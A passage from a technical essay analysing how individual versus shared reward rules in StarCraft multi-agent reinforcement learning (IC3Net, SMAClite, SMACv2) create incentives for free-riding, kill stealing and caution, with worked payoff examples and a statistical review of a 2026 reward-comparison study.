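Hiding is therefore slightly better in a victory and clearly worse in a defeat, and it makes defeat more likely. If the team would win 75% of its battles with the marine fighting, hiding becomes the worse choice once it lowers that rate by only about 1.3 percentage points. If the health bonus still applies after a victory, the threshold is about 11 points.

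The terminal rewards thus offset the incentive to hide only when the team needs every marine to win. They don't change the difference between 1.00 and 0.87, because a marine that fired once receives the same 15 points for winning as the marine that did most of the shooting. If the team would win comfortably without one of its marines, that marine can still gain by landing one early hit and retreating.

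### IC3Net's results

Singh and colleagues compared IC3Net with CommNet and with two kinds of agents that could not communicate, one that received individual rewards and one that received the average of the team's rewards. CommNet also used averaged rewards. The training commands for the two non-communicating kinds differ in a single setting in the experiments' code repository, *IC3Net* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018), so comparing them isolates the effect of averaging.

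The table shows the percentage of battles won, over five training runs. In the two exploration tasks, ten medics have to find a single enemy medic that doesn't fight:

| Task | Individual reward, no communication | Averaged reward, no communication | CommNet | IC3Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat, 10 marines v 3 Zealots | 74.6 | 51.8 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| Exploration, 50 × 50 map | 35.4 | 18.0 | 9.2 | 64.2 |
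| Exploration, 75 × 75 map | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 17.0 |

Among agents that couldn't communicate, individual rewards raised the win rate in combat by about 23 percentage points. Any free-riding the rule encouraged did not cancel the benefit of a clearer learning signal. The advantage disappeared among agents that could communicate, where CommNet performed as well as IC3Net.

Singh and colleagues suggest that combat is fairly easy for units that have learned to stay together and focus their fire, and that the large reward for winning helped CommNet. In support of this, a simple script that sent every marine to attack the closest enemy won 76.6% of its battles, although, unlike the learning agents, it could see the whole map and use the game's automatic pathfinding. The marines did need to cooperate, since the learning agents easily reached a 100% win rate against the ten marines when they controlled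 the three Zealots instead.

Individual rewards helped more in exploration, where the reward rule gives agents less opportunity to free-ride. Each medic loses 0.05 points per time step until that medic gets close to the enemy, so one that waits while its teammates search keeps losing points. Singh and colleagues observed that CommNet's agents tended to gather in one place and search together, which is slow.

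They did not look for free-riding in the combat task either. Their penalty for time spent out of combat shows they expected some agents to slack, but they report only win rates and battle lengths, with no breakdown of damage by marine.

### Standing nearby and hitting once

A free-rider would have to behave differently under the two rules. Suppose an enemy has its full 45 hit points. One marine hits it for 6 and walks away, a second kills it with seven more shots, and a third stands beside the second without firing. Under BiCNet's rule with $K = 2$, ignoring damage to allies, the first marine receives 3 points, assuming the enemy then drops off that marine's list. The third receives 45/2 = 22.5, as long as it stays close enough to keep the enemy on its own list, and at that distance it may well be shot.

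Under IC3Net's rule, the marine that watched receives nothing for the enemy's death, while the marine that walked away receives the full 1.00, even from the far side of the map.

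## A reward for damage, kills and survival, worked through shot by shot

BiCNet's and IC3Net's rewards credit a marine with damage that its teammates deal, and neither includes a bonus for the killing shot. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward for SMAClite that comes closer to crediting each unit for its own work and includes a kill bonus. SMAClite itself gives the team a joint reward (*On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024), so dividing the reward between agents is an addition to the environment.

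The rule has three parts. An agent that attacks an enemy receives one point for each point of health or shield that the enemy loses in that time step. If the agent kills the enemy, it receives 10 more. When the team wins, each surviving agent receives 200 points divided by the number of agents. Written as a formula, the reward of agent $i$ at time $t$ is

$$r_{i,t} = d_{i,t} + 10\,k_{i,t} + \frac{200}{N}\,w_t\,s_{i,t}$$

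where $d_{i,t}$ is the damage the rule credits to the agent, $k_{i,t}$ is the number of enemies it killed, and $N$ is the number of agents. $w_t$ is 1 if the team has just won and $s_{i,t}$ is 1 if the agent's unit is alive; otherwise they are 0. Kapoor and colleagues then scale the points so that the group can earn at most 20. The examples below use raw points.

Suppose one marine fires the first seven shots at an enemy marine and another fires the eighth. The first receives 6 points per shot, or 42 in total. The second receives 13 points for its single shot, 3 for damage and 10 for the kill, so it collects 24% of the reward after dealing 7% of the damage.

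If one marine in a team of five managed to fire the killing shot on all six enemies, it would earn 78 points for six shots. The other four would each earn 63 points, for an average of ten and a half shots each. Kill stealing would therefore earn a marine somewhat more than its teammates for much less shooting.

### What the experiments rewarded

Kapoor and colleagues were studying what happens when feedback comes late, so they modified this rule before training agents on it. They added up the rewards from the whole battle and gave the agents the total at the end. Their method, TAR², learns to divide that total among agents and time steps.

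Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² with five marines against six. It earned more reward than every alternative except one, in which all the marines received the team's reward at each time step. They call that alternative an oracle because people designed its reward by hand for this task. No marine in any of their settings received only the points for its own damage, kills and survival.

Adding up the rewards removes the incentive to steal kills, since a kill adds 10 points to the total whoever fires the last shot. The total still depends on how many marines survive. A team that wins with all five alive gets 530 raw points, or 20 after scaling. If only two survive, the survival reward falls from 200 points to 80 and the team gets 410, or about 15.5. Both victories would score 20 under SMAClite's joint reward, so a score of 15.5 means something different under each rule. Kapoor and colleagues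 plot average rewards rather than win rates, which makes it hard to tell a win with heavy losses from a narrow defeat.

*TAR2*, a follow-up paper by Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025), compares individual and shared rewards in three football tasks, but not in StarCraft. It warns that rewarding agents solely for their own contributions "can induce greediness and discourage cooperative behavior". Its SMAClite results, from three battles, compare only different ways of dividing a delayed team reward. The rest of this section is therefore about which actions earn greedy agents more reward under the SMAClite rule.

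### Shoot or wait

After six shots of 6 damage, an enemy marine has 9 of its 45 hit points left. Two allied marines have it in range, and each can shoot or wait without knowing what the other will do. We assume that a marine that shoots now will be reloading in the next time step, so if only one shoots, the other can then take the last shot unopposed.

If both shoot, the enemy dies at once. They share the 9 points of damage and the 10-point bonus evenly, so each receives 9.5. If only one shoots, it receives 6 points and leaves the enemy with 3 hit points. The marine that waited then kills the enemy and receives 13. If both wait, neither earns anything. The table gives the first marine's reward, then the second's:

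| | Second marine shoots | Second marine waits |
|---|---|---|
| First marine shoots | 9.5, 9.5 | 6, 13 |
| First marine waits | 13, 6 | 0, 0 |

A marine that expects its teammate to shoot does better by waiting, which earns it 13 points instead of 9.5. If it expects its teammate to wait, it should shoot and take the 6 points. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

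The game has two stable outcomes in which one marine always shoots first and the other always waits to finish the enemy. The marine that shoots first has no reason to change, because if it also waited, it would get nothing. Agents that learn separately, or that share a network but receive identity numbers, could settle into either outcome.

There is also an equilibrium in which both marines behave the same way and choose at random. Let $q$ be the probability that a marine shoots. Each is willing to randomise only if shooting and waiting earn the same on average:

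$$9.5q + 6(1-q) = 13q$$

This gives $q = 6/9.5$, or about 0.63. Both marines then shoot 40% of the time, exactly one shoots 47% of the time, and both wait 14% of the time. Each earns about 8.2 points on average, less than the 9.5 it would earn if both always shot. In 60% of cases the enemy survives to fire again, although the marines could have killed it immediately.

Having another enemy in range may not remove the incentive to wait for a kill. Shooting a fresh enemy earns 6 points, but the marine would then be reloading when the chance of a kill came.

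Kapoor and colleagues contrast greedy learning with a team objective. Under the team objective, neither marine would gain by holding back, because the kill earns the pair 19 points however they divide the shots.

### Changing the kill bonus

Without a kill bonus, each marine receives 4.5 points if both shoot. If only one shoots, it receives 6 and the other receives 3. Shooting is now better whatever the other marine does, because a marine receives 4.5 rather than 3 if the other shoots, and 6 rather than 0 if the other waits.

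Dividing the bonus in proportion to damage has the same effect. Suppose the marines split the 10 points according to how much of the last 9 hit points each removed. A marine that shoots first gets two thirds of the bonus and earns 12.7 points in all, while the one that waits earns 6.3. If both shoot at once, each still earns 9.5, so a marine that waits while its teammate shoots earns 3.2 points less than if it had shot too.

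A designer might prefer to divide the bonus over all 45 hit points, so the marines that fired the first six shots also get a share. That leaves only 2 points of the bonus for the last 9 hit points. If both marines shoot, they earn 5.5 each. If only one does, it earns 7.3 and the other earns 3.7, so shooting is still always better.

The bonus need not be as large as 10 to make waiting attractive. If $B$ is the bonus, a marine that waits for its teammate's shot earns $3 + B$, and one that joins in earns $(9 + B)/2$. Waiting is better when $B$ is greater than 3. More generally, when each shot deals $d$ damage and two shots are enough to kill an enemy with $h$ hit points but one is not, waiting is better when

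$$B > 2d - h$$

The right-hand side is the damage the team would waste if both marines fired. With 6-damage shots, this waste is always less than 6, so a bonus of 10 makes waiting attractive whenever an enemy marine is exactly two shots from death.

### Finishing an enemy can be the right thing to do

Removing the kill bonus creates a different problem, because a greedy marine would then shoot an undamaged enemy instead of finishing one with 3 hit points left.

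*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes good micromanagement as maximising damage to the enemy while minimising damage received. Killing the wounded enemy does less damage now but prevents damage later.

For greedy agents, the bonus that encourages marines to finish enemies also encourages them to wait. In the example, a marine prefers finishing the wounded enemy to shooting a fresh one when $3 + B > 6$, or $B > 3$. Waiting also becomes better than joining a teammate's attack when $B > 3$.

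The match follows from the rewards for the first and last shots. When two marines fire together, each has an even chance of firing the first shot, worth 6, or the last, worth $3 + B$. If the last shot is worth more, a marine does better by making sure it gets that one. Under this simple model, any fixed bonus for the last shot that is large enough to make greedy marines finish wounded enemies also gives them a reason to hold their fire.

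Dividing the bonus by damage over the enemy's whole life is a partial solution. A marine that fired all seven earlier shots has dealt 42 of the 45 points of damage. It gets its 9.3 points of the bonus only when the enemy dies, so it benefits if any marine fires the last shot. A marine that hasn't yet hit the enemy would earn only 3.7 points for removing the last 3 hit points. It would still earn more by shooting a fresh enemy, for 6 points now and another 1.3 if that enemy dies.

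A marine that walks into range and immediately kills a wounded enemy has helped the team, even if it collects far more reward than its damage would justify. The problem is a marine that stands in range with a loaded weapon while its teammates shoot, then takes the last shot, because its waiting delays the kill. A simple count of last hits does not distinguish between the two.

### When several marines hit at once

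The 9.5 points for shooting together depend on how the rule credits simultaneous hits, which Kapoor and colleagues do not specify. In SMAClite, the credit can be divided exactly because units act one after another in random order. The marine that acts first would remove 6 hit points and earn 6 points, and the other would remove the last 3 and earn 13. Each would still average 9.5.

Read literally, however, the rule gives every attacker all the health that its target lost during the time step. If both marines shoot, each receives 9 points for the damage and has an even chance of the kill bonus, for an average of 14. Shooting becomes the better choice even when the teammate shoots, because waiting still earns only 13.

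The next table compares the versions. Both marines receive nothing in any of them if both wait.

| Rule | Both shoot | One shoots, one waits | Best choice if the teammate shoots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for the last shot | 9.5 each | 6 and 13 | Wait |
| No kill bonus | 4.5 each | 6 and 3 | Shoot |
| Bonus divided by damage | 9.5 each | 12.7 and 6.3 | Shoot |
| Every attacker credited with the full damage, bonus for the last shot | 14 each | 6 and 13 | Shoot |

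The literal reading solves the waiting problem by counting the same damage once for each marine that shoots. If $k$ marines shoot a fresh enemy together, they deal $6k$ damage, but each receives $6k$ points and the group receives $6k^2$. Five marines would each receive 30 points, or 150 in total, for 30 damage, while a marine that shot another enemy alone would receive 6.

Greedy marines would therefore shoot the enemy that the others are shooting, which encourages both focus fire and overkill. Suppose three marines are about to kill an enemy with 15 hit points left. A fourth could earn 6 points by shooting a fresh enemy. If it fires at the dying one instead and the rule counts its shot as an attack, it earns 15 points for a shot that wasn't needed. The group's total reward could also exceed the intended maximum of 20, because the scaling works only if the rule counts each hit point once.

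### What a single step leaves out

The shoot-or-wait example assumes that if both marines wait, they lose their chance for good, but in a battle they could try again. Suppose they face the same choice after every step in which both wait, and that delay only reduces their reward by the usual discount of 1% per step. In the equilibrium where both behave the same way, each marine shoots less than 1% of the time, because it loses very little by holding out for the 13 points.

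A marine gains 3.5 points by waiting for its teammate's shot instead of joining in. But waiting leaves the enemy alive for one more step, which raises the marine's risk of dying and losing later rewards. If that risk lowers its expected reward by more than 3.5 points, the marine should shoot. Marines should therefore be more willing to wait when the wounded enemy is firing at someone else.

A larger team increases competition for the kill. With a third marine in range, the enemy may already be dead by the next time step if one marine waits. But each marine also has more teammates whose shots it can wait for.

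Learning agents also explore at random and adapt to one another, so they may not reach an equilibrium. The example therefore can't show how often trained agents would wait.

### The price of staying alive

In a team of five, a marine that is alive when its team wins receives 40 points, nearly as much as it would get from seven ordinary shots. If the team has a 50% chance of winning, staying alive is worth 20 points on average. A shot that deals 6 damage is therefore not worth taking if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the marine's risk of dying, because 0.3 × 20 = 6. This calculation ignores the shot's effect on the chance of victory and the damage the marine could deal later if it lived.

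A last shot worth 13 points justifies up to 65 percentage points of added risk, so the rule encourages a marine to take risks for a kill that it would not take for ordinary damage.

The threshold also depends on the chance of victory. At 90%, survival is worth 36 points, so a 6-point shot is worth taking only if it adds less than about 17 percentage points to the marine's risk of dying. At 10%, survival is worth 4 points, and the marine should take the shot even if it will certainly die. Greedy marines would therefore fight recklessly when they are losing and become more cautious as victory becomes more likely.

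Because the rule divides the 200 points among all the agents, caution pays more in small teams. The table keeps the 6-point shot and the 50% chance of winning for comparison, although other units deal different amounts of damage:

| Agents in the team | Payment for surviving a victory | Largest added risk of death worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 12 percentage points |
| 5 | 40 | 30 percentage points |
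| 8 | 25 | 48 percentage points |
| 10 | 20 | 60 percentage points |
| 24 | 8.3 | Any |

The survival reward also allows some free-riding. A marine that hides while its four teammates win receives 40 points. But hiding for the whole battle is a poor strategy for a marine if it can fight effectively. A marine that deals a fifth of the damage and gets a fifth of the kills receives 66 points even if it dies, and 106 if it survives and its team wins.

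The incentive to retreat grows towards the end of the fight. When one undamaged enemy marine is left, the whole team can earn only 55 more points from damage and the kill, while each marine that survives will receive 40. A wounded marine then has good reason to retreat and let the others kill the last enemy.

Some reward for survival may still be useful. Michalski and colleagues watched three Stalkers, which are ranged Protoss units, fight five Zealots by shooting and retreating. The Stalkers became careless about retreating once only a few Zealots were left, probably because SMAClite's joint reward has no penalty for dying. In a team of three, the survival reward would be worth 67 points to each Stalker, which would discourage this carelessness.

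### Units that should draw fire

The rule penalizes a marine for being hit only if the hit kills it. An enemy marine needs eight shots to kill it, so the first seven don't lower its reward. A unit can therefore draw fire for a while and then withdraw without penalty.

Agents trained on SMAClite's joint reward learned to do this. In a battle against a spine crawler, a powerful defensive structure that can't move, Michalski and colleagues saw one of two Stalkers draw its fire. When that Stalker's health was very low, it backed away, and the spine crawler targeted the other. In another battle, the Zealots, which can take more hits, drew fire away from the allied Stalkers.

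The survival reward becomes a problem when the team needs a unit to stay in front even though it will probably die. Suppose five marines have a 50% chance of winning, and each has a 60% chance of surviving if they win. Each can expect 40 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12 points for survival.

Now suppose that one marine steps forward to draw fire. This raises the team's chance of winning to 70%. The four marines behind it now have a 70% chance of surviving a victory, while the chance for the marine in front falls to 20%:

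| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marine in front | 12 | 5.6 |
| Each of the other four | 12 | 19.6 |
| Team | 60 | 84 |

The sacrifice makes victory much more likely and raises the team's expected reward by 24 points, but the marine in front loses 6.4 points. A marine that maximizes only its own reward would stay back unless it could deal enough extra damage from the new position to make up that loss.

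Foerster and colleagues' objection that individual rewards often fail to encourage sacrifice therefore applies here. The problem would be smaller if the rule gave every agent 40 points for victory, whether or not its unit survived. The marine in front would then gain 8 points from the higher chance of winning. But a marine that hid throughout the battle would also get 40 points, as would one that died without achieving anything.

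### Healers and units that explode

A medivac receives no reward under this rule for healing its teammates. In SMAClite, healers restore 9 health points per second, so a medivac can restore 90 in ten seconds, the full health of two marines. That could keep two marines in the fight, but the marines would receive all the reward for the damage they go on to deal.

The medivac is rewarded only for surviving a victory. In MMM2, where it fights in a team of ten with marines and marauders (tougher infantry with stronger attacks), that reward is 20 points. Suppose that if the medivac hides, the team has a 50% chance of winning and the medivac has a 90% chance of surviving a victory. Its expected reward is 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 points. If coming forward to heal raises the team's chance of winning to 60% but lowers the medivac's chance of surviving a victory to 70%, its expected reward is 20 × 0.6 × 0.7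 = 8.4 points. A medivac that maximizes its own reward would therefore hide, even though healing helps the team win.

The battles in which Kapoor and colleagues tested TAR² contain no healers, so this problem did not arise. A designer could give a medivac one point of reward for each point of health it restores. That would make healing worthwhile, but the medivac would also receive more reward when its teammates were hit more often.

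Hiding is not always selfish, though. Michalski and colleagues report that agents trained on the joint reward, which includes nothing for survival, kept their medivac at a safe distance until all the enemy marines were dead. The enemy units attack healers first, so protecting the medivac was good tactics.

Banelings are small Zerg creatures that explode when they attack, so a baneling that attacks cannot collect the survival reward. In a team of 24 this hardly matters, because the reward is only 8.3 points, less than a baneling earns for killing a single enemy. In a team of five, a baneling that expected to win would give up almost 40 points by exploding, and might earn more by waiting for its teammates.

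The small reward each unit gets in a large team could lead the Zerglings that fight beside the banelings to attack too early. In the same 24-unit battle, Michalski and colleagues saw the allied Zerglings move aside while the banelings absorbed the first attack, then return to kill the remaining enemies. Under the individual rule, a greedy Zergling would get no reward while it waited. With a 50% chance of victory, it would risk only about 4 points by charging in early, and it might gain more than that from the damage it dealt before it died. The individual rule could therefore discourage a useful delay, even though it encouraged a harmful delay in the shoot-or-wait example.

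Enemy healers give agents another way to earn extra reward. In MMM2, agents trained on the joint reward left the enemy medivac alive until last. They stopped shooting damaged enemies so that the medivac could heal them, then shot them again for more reward. Their average score was 24.63, above the nominal maximum of 20. Michalski and colleagues say this doesn't work in SMAC, because its code subtracts reward when enemies recover health. That seems to conflict with Samvelyan's account of agents farming Protoss shields, unless the agents he described trained on a different version of the reward.

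Under the individual rule, marines would still earn points for shooting restored health, but greedy agents would find it harder to keep the enemy medivac alive. Every marine that shoots healed enemies benefits from leaving the medivac alone. However, a marine that kills it collects the damage points and the kill bonus for itself, while the whole team loses the chance to shoot the same health twice. Here, one agent's greed could bring the team closer to what its designers wanted.

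## A 2026 comparison of individual and shared rewards in SMACv2

Kapoor and colleagues described a reward for each unit's own damage, kills and survival, but never trained marines on it alone. Researchers at Softmax, an AI start-up in San Francisco, have since directly compared splitting the team's reward by damage with splitting it equally in SMACv2, in their July 2026 workshop paper *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry*. They mainly wanted to know whether the choice of reward could be detected inside the agents' neural network, so they measured how much the agents differed from one another as well as how often they won.

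### Two rewards with the same total

The battle is protoss_5_vs_5, in which five Protoss units fight five others. Ellis and colleagues set the odds for each unit at 45% for a Stalker, 45% for a Zealot and 10% for a Colossus, a large walker so powerful that the outcome of a battle with many of them depends on which side uses theirs best. The enemy team gets the same mix of types.

If $R$ is the team's reward and $d_i$ is the damage credited to agent $i$, the two rewards for a team of five are

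$$r_i^{\text{individual}} = R\,\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad r_i^{\text{shared}} = \frac{R}{5}$$

Suppose the team earns 30 points for damage, with 12 coming from one Stalker and none from a Zealot. The individual rule gives the Stalker 12 points and the Zealot none. The shared rule gives each of them 6.

The rewards total 30 points under both rules, so only their division differs. This makes the comparison cleaner than it would be with the earlier rules, because several marines can each receive full credit for the same damage under IC3Net's rule, and the team's total depends on how many marines survive under the SMAClite rule.

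SMACv2 also fixes a bug in SMAC that could reward allied units when enemies healed. The fix matters in Protoss battles, where shields regenerate.

The Softmax researchers trained the agents with MAPPO for 4 million steps. All five units were controlled by one recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. In half the runs, the researchers hid each unit's own type from it. The two rewards and two kinds of observation gave four conditions. The researchers trained three seeds per condition (separate runs that start from different random numbers) and tested each in 32 battles.

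### Dividing the kill and victory bonuses

Besides damage, SMACv2's team reward includes 10 points for each kill and 200 for victory, and it isn't obvious which agents should receive these points. A rule that splits the reward among agents according to the damage each deals must set a period over which to count that damage, and the choice of period greatly affects kill stealing.

Take two marines and a single enemy marine. The first marine deals 42 damage with seven shots, and the second removes the last 3 hit points. The team earns 45 + 10 + 200 = 255 raw points, which a designer could divide in at least three ways:

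| How the rule divides the reward | First marine | Second marine |
|---|---|---|
| Each time step's reward by damage in that step | 42 | 213 |
| The whole battle's reward by damage in the battle | 238 | 17 |
| Kill bonus by damage to that enemy, victory bonus equally | 151.3 | 103.7 |

Under the step-by-step version, the second marine gets the kill bonus and the whole victory bonus because only it dealt damage in the final step. The incentive to steal kills is much stronger than under the SMAClite rule, which would give these two marines 142 and 113 points if both survived. If the last enemy has 9 hit points left, the marines average 109.5 points when they fire together, but a marine that lets its teammate shoot first and then finishes the enemy gets 213.

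Dividing the whole battle's reward in proportion to damage removes this reason to wait, since a marine that holds its fire gives up part of its share. But the kill bonus no longer encourages marines to finish wounded enemies, because it is spread over all the damage in the battle. A team that kills six enemy marines earns a reward of 530 points for dealing 270 damage, so in a victory each point of damage earns about 2 points of reward. An ordinary shot of 6 damage then earns about 12 points, and a shot that finishes an enemy with 3 hit points earns about 6.

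Anyone who wants to use the Softmax results as evidence about kill stealing should therefore check in the code which of these divisions the agents trained on. If they trained on the step-by-step version, they had a strong reason to compete for last shots and still won at least as often as agents with a shared reward. If they trained on one of the other two, they had little reason to steal kills, and the result mostly concerns free-riding.

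An idle unit earns nothing under any of the three except for an equal share of the victory bonus in the last.

### Win rates

The table gives the average win rate and its spread across the three seeds. Each condition had 96 test battles, and the last column converts the averages into battles won:

| Own type | Reward | Win rate | Battles won out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Individual | 0.48 ± 0.18 | 46 |
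| Visible | Shared | 0.39 ± 0.07 | 37 |
| Hidden | Individual | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 37 |
| Hidden | Shared | 0.24 ± 0.07 | 23 |

Agents with individual rewards won more often in both comparisons. With three seeds per condition, the standard error of the difference between two averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2}{3}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. When units could see their type, the gap was 0.09 and its standard error about 0.11, so the seeds alone could easily have produced it. A conventional 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +0.5. It includes the possibility that individual rewards do serious harm.

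When the type was hidden, the gap was 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.04. Three seeds can support only this gap of the two, and only tentatively. The averages and spreads imply that the worst run with individual rewards beat the best run with shared rewards. But even if the reward made no difference, one group would have a 2 in 20 chance of beating the other this completely, because six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways.

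The standard error of 0.04 is probably too small as well. If an agent wins 39% of its battles in the long run, its win rate in samples of 32 battles will vary by about 0.09 through luck alone. The three seeds with individual rewards and hidden types varied by only 0.02, which must be partly coincidence. With 96 battles on each side, luck alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.07, before any real variation between seeds. By that measure, the gap is a little over two standard errors.

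Individual rewards lead by an average of 0.12 across the two comparisons, with a standard error of about 0.06, which is some evidence in their favour. The lead is 0.15 when units can't see their type and 0.09 when they can, but these gaps are much too close to show that individual rewards help more in the first case.

Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.09 would have required about 36 seeds per condition, given the spread between seeds when the type was visible. In *HiComm* (2026), which tests a method for communication between agents, one run of 10 million steps in SMACv2's five-unit battles took about 48 hours on a machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, the twelve Softmax runs would take about 230 hours, and 36 seeds for each of just the two conditions with visible types would take nearly two months.

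The length of training, 4 million steps, could matter too. Ellis and colleagues trained their SMACv2 baselines for 10 million steps, and MAPPO was still improving at the end on several of the larger maps. A clearer reward signal should help agents learn faster, so individual rewards could be ahead at 4 million steps without producing a better final policy.

### Three measures of how agents differ

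The first of the Softmax measures concerns the network's internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each unit from what that unit has seen. The researchers wanted to know how many distinct patterns these states contain. In the standard definition of effective rank, we put the states into a matrix with one row per agent and find its singular values $\sigma_k$, which give the strength of each independent pattern. Then

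$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l}, \qquad \text{EffRank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Dividing by the number of agents $n$ makes teams of different sizes comparable. If all five agents have the same internal state, the matrix contains one pattern and the measure is 1/5 = 0.2. If it contains five equally strong patterns, the measure is 1. Two patterns with strengths 5 and 1 have an effective rank of 1.57, or 0.31 per agent, which is about what the Softmax team observed.

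The second measure compares what the agents do. In each situation the network assigns a probability $\pi_i(a)$ to every action $a$ of agent $i$, and the measure is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence over all ordered pairs of agents:

$$D_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sum_a \pi_i(a)\ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\pi_j(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when all agents have the same action probabilities. If one agent attacks with probability 0.85 and retreats with probability 0.15, and another does the reverse, the divergence between them is 0.7 × ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.21.

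For the third measure, the researchers trained a classifier to guess a unit's type from the network's internal state. Its score is the proportion of correct guesses. With $M$ test cases, where $h_m$ is the internal state, $y_m$ the true type and $f$ the classifier,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[f(h_m) = y_m]$$

If the classifier predicts the right type for 75 of 100 states, its accuracy is 0.75. The classifier is not used in the battle. High accuracy means that the network contains information about the unit's type, whether or not the network uses it.

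Effective rank and action divergence are cheap to compute, adding less than 5% to the cost of training.

### Roles followed what the agents could see

When units could see their type, the internal measures were almost the same under both rewards. Effective rank per agent was 0.31 ± 0.03 under one and 0.29 ± 0.02 under the other, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.75 ± 0.05 and 0.73 ± 0.05. Hiding the type reduced the accuracy to 0.49 under both rewards.

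The researchers compare these accuracies with a chance level of one third, since there are three types. By that standard, hiding the type removed a little over 60% of the signal. But the three types are not equally common. A classifier that ignored the network altogether and always answered "Stalker" would be right about 45% of the time. Measured against that, accuracy fell from nearly 30 percentage points above the baseline to only 4, and the network had almost no usable information about the unit's type once the researchers hid it. (One third would be the right baseline if the researchers balanced the types before testing. The mix also shifts during a battle if some types tend to die sooner.)

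It isn't surprising that the choice of reward made so little difference here. A Zealot has to get close to its target, whereas a Stalker can shoot from a distance, so a team plays better if the network treats them differently, whether it learns from individual rewards or from the team average. Because SMACv2 draws the types at random for each battle, the network can't learn that agent number 3 is always a Zealot. It has to take the type from its input and carry it through to the choice of action.

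Even an untrained network would probably preserve some of that information, because its internal state already depends on its input. The accuracy of 0.75 therefore isn't good evidence that the agents learned roles. A better test would use roles that the agents have to work out among themselves. The Softmax researchers recommend testing persistent roles that aren't directly visible.

A unit could still get hints about its hidden type. For example, a Zealot can attack only very near enemies, and a recurrent network could remember which enemies had been in range. The classifier's accuracy of 0.49 suggests that the agents made little use of such hints, at least in a form it could detect.

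### Reward showed up in behaviour

In the runs where units could see their type, agents tended to behave more differently from one another under individual rewards (action divergence 1.23 ± 0.06) than under the shared reward (1.07 ± 0.20). The gap of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.12, and the Softmax researchers say only that the measure "leans higher". They conclude from this and the win rates that reward mainly affects behaviour, though the evidence for that effect is less consistent than the evidence that reward does not affect the internal measures.

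All five units used the same network, so any difference in their action probabilities had to come from different inputs or memories. Some of that difference would arise without specialisation, because a unit with three enemies in range can choose attacks that a unit with none can't.

Greater divergence isn't necessarily good for the team. Suppose all five units attack with probability 0.9 and stand still with probability 0.1, so the divergence is zero. If one of them becomes a free-rider and reverses those probabilities, its divergence from each teammate is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.76. Four of the ten pairs include the idle unit, so the average rises to 0.70. Divergence would also be higher than in a team where everyone fires if one unit held back for the last shot, or if a Zealot drew fire while the Stalkers shot.

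The researchers did not count last shots, units that waited with an enemy in range, or units that stayed idle. Reporting each unit's damage would have been especially useful, because the individual reward already requires measuring it. If one unit in the shared-reward teams regularly dealt almost no damage, free-riding would be a plausible reason for their lower win rates. If damage was spread as evenly as in the other teams, a noisier learning signal would be more likely.

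A simple damage count would not settle the matter in teams of mixed types either. About 41% of randomly drawn five-unit Protoss teams include at least one Colossus. If the Colossus deals half the damage, it receives half the reward under the individual rule, while a Zealot that kept the enemy away from it may receive very little. A Zealot that maximizes its own reward therefore has a reason to leave the Colossus and attack enemies itself. The win rates suggest that this did not severely weaken the teams, but they are averages over battles with and without a Colossus.

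### An earlier version had the opposite results

The paper's earlier abstract, *Feedback Attribution Determines Representation Geometry*, makes a much stronger claim. It reports that the choice of reward changed all three measures in Tribal Village, a grid world where agents gather resources and build. The classifier identified an agent's role 92% of the time under individual rewards and 37% of the time under team-averaged rewards. Team averaging also lowered the effective rank per agent from 0.22 to less than half that, and the action divergence from 0.12 to exactly zero.

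Those runs used 12 agents and mixed the two rewards in different proportions. *rl-workshop-2026*, the online collection of trained networks from that version, gives the formula:

$$r_i^{\alpha} = (1-\alpha)\,r_i + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_j r_j$$

With $\alpha = 0$ each agent keeps its own reward, and with $\alpha = 1$ every agent receives the team average. The intermediate condition used $\alpha = 0.8$. If one of the 12 agents earns 12 points and the others earn nothing, that agent receives 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points and each of the others receives 0.8. The total is still 12. An agent that takes a 10-point bonus from a teammate gains only 2 points, because the average stays the same, while an idle agent still receives 80% of the average. The earlier abstract reports that the mixed condition fell between the other two on the measures.

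One reason to distrust these results is that the agents failed a basic check against agents that did nothing or acted at random, according to notes published with the networks. An action divergence of exactly zero means that all 12 agents had identical action probabilities, wherever they were and whatever they saw. This looks more like a collapsed policy than a team that cooperates too closely. The strong link between reward and internal structure may therefore have come from agents that had not learned the task. In the July paper, which emphasizes that its agents were competent, the link disappeared.

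The earlier StarCraft runs also gave the opposite result. After 2 million steps in a SMACv2 battle with six Terran (human faction) units, agents with individual rewards won 1.7% of the time and agents with shared rewards won 25%. Each condition again had three seeds.

Healers could explain part of the low win rate. Each Terran unit has a 10% chance of being a medivac, which deals no damage, so a reward based only on damage gives it nothing to learn from. But about 53% of six-unit teams contain no medivac, so if healers were the whole problem, the agents should have won far more than 1.7% of their battles. More likely, agents with individual rewards had hardly begun to learn after 2 million steps, or something in that version of the reward or the training code held them back.

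The difference between the two versions is larger than either gap in the July results. Race, team size and training time all changed, so we can't say which caused the difference. The later comparison deserves more weight because its agents could fight reasonably well under both rewards. Still, switching to individual rewards in a Terran battle based on the Protoss results would be risky.

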